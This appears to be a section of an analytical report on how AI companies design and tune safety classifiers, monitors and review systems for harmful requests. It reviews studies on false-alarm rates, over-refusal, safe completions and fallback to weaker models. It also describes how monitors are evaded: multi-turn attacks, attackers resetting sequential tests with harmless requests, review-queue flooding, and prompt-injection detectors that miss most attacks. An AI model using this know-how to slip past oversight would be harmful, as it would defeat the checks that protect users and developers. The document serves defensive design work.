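Two classifiers that each catch 95% of harmful requests, with false-alarm rates of 10% and 1%, would catch 90% and wrongly block 0.1% of harmless requests if both had to flag a request to block it. If either could block alone, as in Anthropic's original design, they would catch 99.75% and wrongly block 10.9%.

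Errors are seldom independent, because a toxicologist's question is likely to look dangerous to both classifiers. If r is the correlation between their decisions on harmless requests, then

joint false-alarm rate = F₁F₂ + r√[F₁(1 − F₁)F₂(1 − F₂)]

In the example, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the joint false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.4%. The same correlation on harmful requests raises the joint hit rate only from 90.3% to 90.7%.

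Combining scores, as Anthropic's final system does, keeps more information than combining yes-or-no decisions, but overlap between the classifiers also reduces this gain. A single classifier with a d′ of 3 catches 46% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Averaging the scores of two such classifiers would raise this to 88% if the scores were uncorrelated among harmful requests and among harmless ones, 65% if the correlation within each group were 0.5, and 50% if it were 0.9.

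A second detector is therefore most useful if it works differently from the first. On about 7,000 exchanges from attack tests, the scores of the probe and a classifier agreed less than those of two classifiers, and the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than the two classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the same exchanges they used to measure success, which inflates every pair's results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier.

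### A test of selective review

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested the two-threshold design with Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability. They used it to guard a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound risky. In the version with review, Jev also checked Qwen's answer when a prompt scored between the two thresholds.

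| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Prompts whose answers need review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Block at 50% | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Allow below 30%, block at 90%, review between | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Block at 76.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Allow below 60%, block at 80%, review between | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The original review system refused far fewer harmless prompts than the filter set at 50%, but so did a filter with a higher threshold and no review. At the same refusal rate of 4%, this simple filter let fewer harmful prompts through than the review system. Retuning all the review system's thresholds, including the one for answers, allowed it to stop about five more harmful prompts in 720 than the simple filter.

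That lead is doubtful because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same prompts they used for the comparison, which favours the system with more thresholds to tune. When they also tried tuning on 60% of the prompts and testing on the rest, the best review system sent no prompts to review. Both systems answered 2.8% of the harmful test prompts and refused 14% of the harmless ones, although the tuning had capped refusals at 10%.

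The review was weak. With the original thresholds, it stopped 7 of 36 answers to harmful prompts and 6 of 43 answers to harmless ones, a d′ of about 0.2. This figure slightly understates its accuracy, because some answers to harmful prompts were safe (6 of 40 in a manual check without the filter). Jev was also given the answers without the prompts, an arrangement that Cunningham and colleagues had abandoned, and it was reviewing cases that Jev itself had flagged as uncertain. The study is therefore stronger evidence against this reviewer than against selective review in general.

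*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) used a different model, GPT-5.5, to review possible prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack an AI system. To avoid misses, the study set GPT-5.5's threshold so low that it flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs in calibration. The whole system missed fewer than 1% of attacks only when it sent more than 91.8% of inputs to review, and it still blocked 41–46% of harmless inputs. Because 88% of the test inputs were attacks, the share needing review could be very different in ordinary traffic.

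The fast detectors gave many attacks scores so low that changing the reviewer could not help. Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, missed 93% of attacks at its default threshold and gave the missed ones an average probability of about 1%. Two thresholds help when a detector gives attacks intermediate scores, but few attacks with scores near zero reach review unless the lower threshold is extremely low.

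### Handing the request to a weaker model

The third answer can also be a reply that is less useful to an attacker. When a safety classifier flags a biology request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the system rerouted almost all biology requests at launch, and that the company then retrained the classifier and cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that fallbacks of all kinds, including justified ones, occurred in under 5% of sessions at launch.

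Falling back to a weaker model changes two terms in the formula. C_FR becomes what a legitimate user loses by getting the weaker model's answer, and C_MH becomes the harm that switching prevents. Suppose the weaker answer is a tenth as bad as a refusal for a legitimate user and gives an attacker nothing useful. In the worked example, β* then falls from 1 to 0.1, and the best false-alarm rate rises from 6.7% to 23%. This can justify what Anthropic calls a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that it diverts as a precaution. The case is weaker for professional biologists, for whom the weaker answer may be much more than a tenth as bad as a refusal, and for harms that the weaker model can also help cause.

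The loss is hard to measure. On a set of agent tasks, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% for those Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% for those its safeguards diverted, but the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others.

Users also need to know when the system has switched models. Fable 5 at first switched without notice when it flagged requests about developing advanced AI. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these switches visible. Attackers can learn from a notice that the system has caught them, but without one, a legitimate user may trust a weaker answer or waste hours trying to improve it.

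### Safe partial help

A model can answer only the safe part of a request instead of blocking or allowing all of it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. The older model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded question about firing circuits for pyrotechnics but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 answered the neutral question with a checklist for talking to suppliers and withheld the technical details.

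The training teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Each response then earns a reward of

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A helpful refusal can therefore earn more than a bare one.

In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. Human judges rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 also scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts, though those models differed in many other respects. Among unsafe answers about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's were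 moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Automated graders measured an even larger gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts, of more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety advice scores 2.

The reward works poorly when a missed harm is extremely bad. If a full answer has an h of 1 and a 30% chance of being a severe violation, its expected reward is 0.7. A completely safe partial answer with an h of 0.6 earns only 0.6, so training would favour the full answer. Multiplication also gives a catastrophic answer the same reward as a useless one, zero. Developers still need a separate classifier with its own threshold for the worst harms.

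The later *ALTSTEER* (2026) applies the same idea by steering a model's activations so that it still refuses but explains why and offers constructive alternatives. Safe partial help remains difficult, however, as the models' low scores in Uppaal and colleagues' test showed.

### Asking for context

Asking users why they want something is like challenging an unknown contact. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful requests for penetration testing and similar work differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. But if attackers claim authorization as often as defenders do, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the threshold. Through verification programmes, companies such as OpenAI ask users for evidence that is harder to fake.

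Asking the user works much better when the user isn't an adversary. Someone who told a coding agent to "clean up old branches" has no reason to lie about whether the remote copies should be deleted too. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to deny unauthorized ones and pause ambiguous ones for human approval. Pausing is probably the closest software equivalent of holding fire, because the agent does nothing irreversible while it waits.

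### Adding up evidence over several requests

A single ambiguous request may reveal little about someone's purpose, but twenty may reveal a lot. A sequential test adds up the evidence and decides after each request whether to flag the user, clear them or keep watching. The running total after n requests is

S = ln(LR₁) + ln(LR₂) + … + ln(LRₙ)

The classic version of the test flags the user when S reaches about ln[(1 − m)/F] and clears them when S falls to about ln[m/(1 − F)], where F is the target false-alarm rate and m is the target miss rate. With an F of 0.1% and an m of 5%, these limits are 6.9 and −3.0. If each request separates harmful from harmless users with a d′ of 1, the test needs roughly 13 requests on average to decide about a harmful user and 6 for a harmless one. A test that used a fixed number of requests would need about 23 for the same error rates.

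The formula assumes that each request adds independent evidence and that harmful users behave consistently, but real attackers could get themselves cleared by sending harmless requests. A company can prevent this by never letting the total fall below zero, but then even an innocent user will eventually reach the upper limit by chance unless old evidence expires.

Looking at whole conversations seems necessary. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that models that seemed robust to single harmful requests complied much more when a simulated user spread the same goal over several turns. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen (2026) reports that a monitor that uses earlier turns scored 0.84 on F1, a measure combining hit rate and precision, compared with 0.67 for two existing filters. Albrethsen's listed address is a company, Highflame, so an independent test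 would be useful.

Such results can also come from a shortcut. The classifiers in *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) detected multi-turn attacks almost perfectly, but largely because they could count the turns. A monitor that relied on turn count would flag anyone who talks for a long time. A weaker signal early in conversations still predicted attacks better than chance.

A single well-chosen threshold sometimes works better than a formal sequential test. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, setting both to limit the chance of a false alarm anywhere in a conversation or answer. One version of the sequential test caught the most harm in multi-turn attack conversations, but the simple threshold caught the most in single answers and raised its alarms earlier in both settings. In the multi-turn test, the classifier reread the whole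 conversation at each turn, so its latest score already included evidence from earlier turns. The case for a sequential test is stronger when requests come from separate conversations that no classifier reads together.

OpenAI uses a rougher form of accumulated evidence. According to OpenAI, an account that has recently sent many risky requests about cybersecurity or biology can face extra checks on every request it sends to some GPT-5.6 models, including requests on other subjects. The checks end once the account's recent activity no longer meets the company's criteria.

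### Delay, privacy and overloaded reviewers

Delay is part of C_R, and how much it adds depends on the situation. In Lan and colleagues' test, the reviewing model took 3.9 seconds on average, while the fastest detector took 0.04. A few seconds may not matter to someone who wants a long report, but they would ruin a live voice conversation. In air defence, waiting is most dangerous when the target is hostile, so C_R rises with P, and a ballistic missile may leave no time for review. Delay is less dangerous for a chatbot, because an unsent answer can't hurt anyone while a classifier checks it.

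Reviews by people also expose private conversations, and sequential tests require a company to keep a record of what each person has asked. OpenAI limits access when suspicious activity builds up, and for organizations whose data it has agreed not to retain, it also blocks individual suspicious cybersecurity requests. Records can also implicate the wrong people. If a business doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, the whole organization can lose access because of one user's activity. A company can reduce the intrusion by storing only scores, deleting them after a fixed period and letting people appeal, though a reviewer who sees only scores will find it harder to correct the classifier's mistakes.

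The number of reviews may be the hardest limit. At one minute each, the 232,000 reviews per million requests in the worked example would take a person about 3,900 hours. Even the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalated would take over 900 hours per million exchanges. The 0.05% that the complete system flagged would take about eight hours, so people can check the final flags, but another model has to do most of the screening.

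A review queue can also fill up suddenly. When Yu and colleagues moved their river system to ten new sites, its check for unfamiliar data sent every day's data from every site to review. A new kind of user could similarly overload a chatbot's reviewers, and attackers could flood the queue on purpose.

The system therefore needs a rule for cases that nobody has time to review. For sensitive security actions, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed" when review is unavailable, meaning that the agent must not proceed. Applying that rule to every request in the worked example would refuse 23% of the harmless ones. Returning to the single threshold until reviewers catch up would refuse 6.7% of them and give the lowest total cost possible without review.
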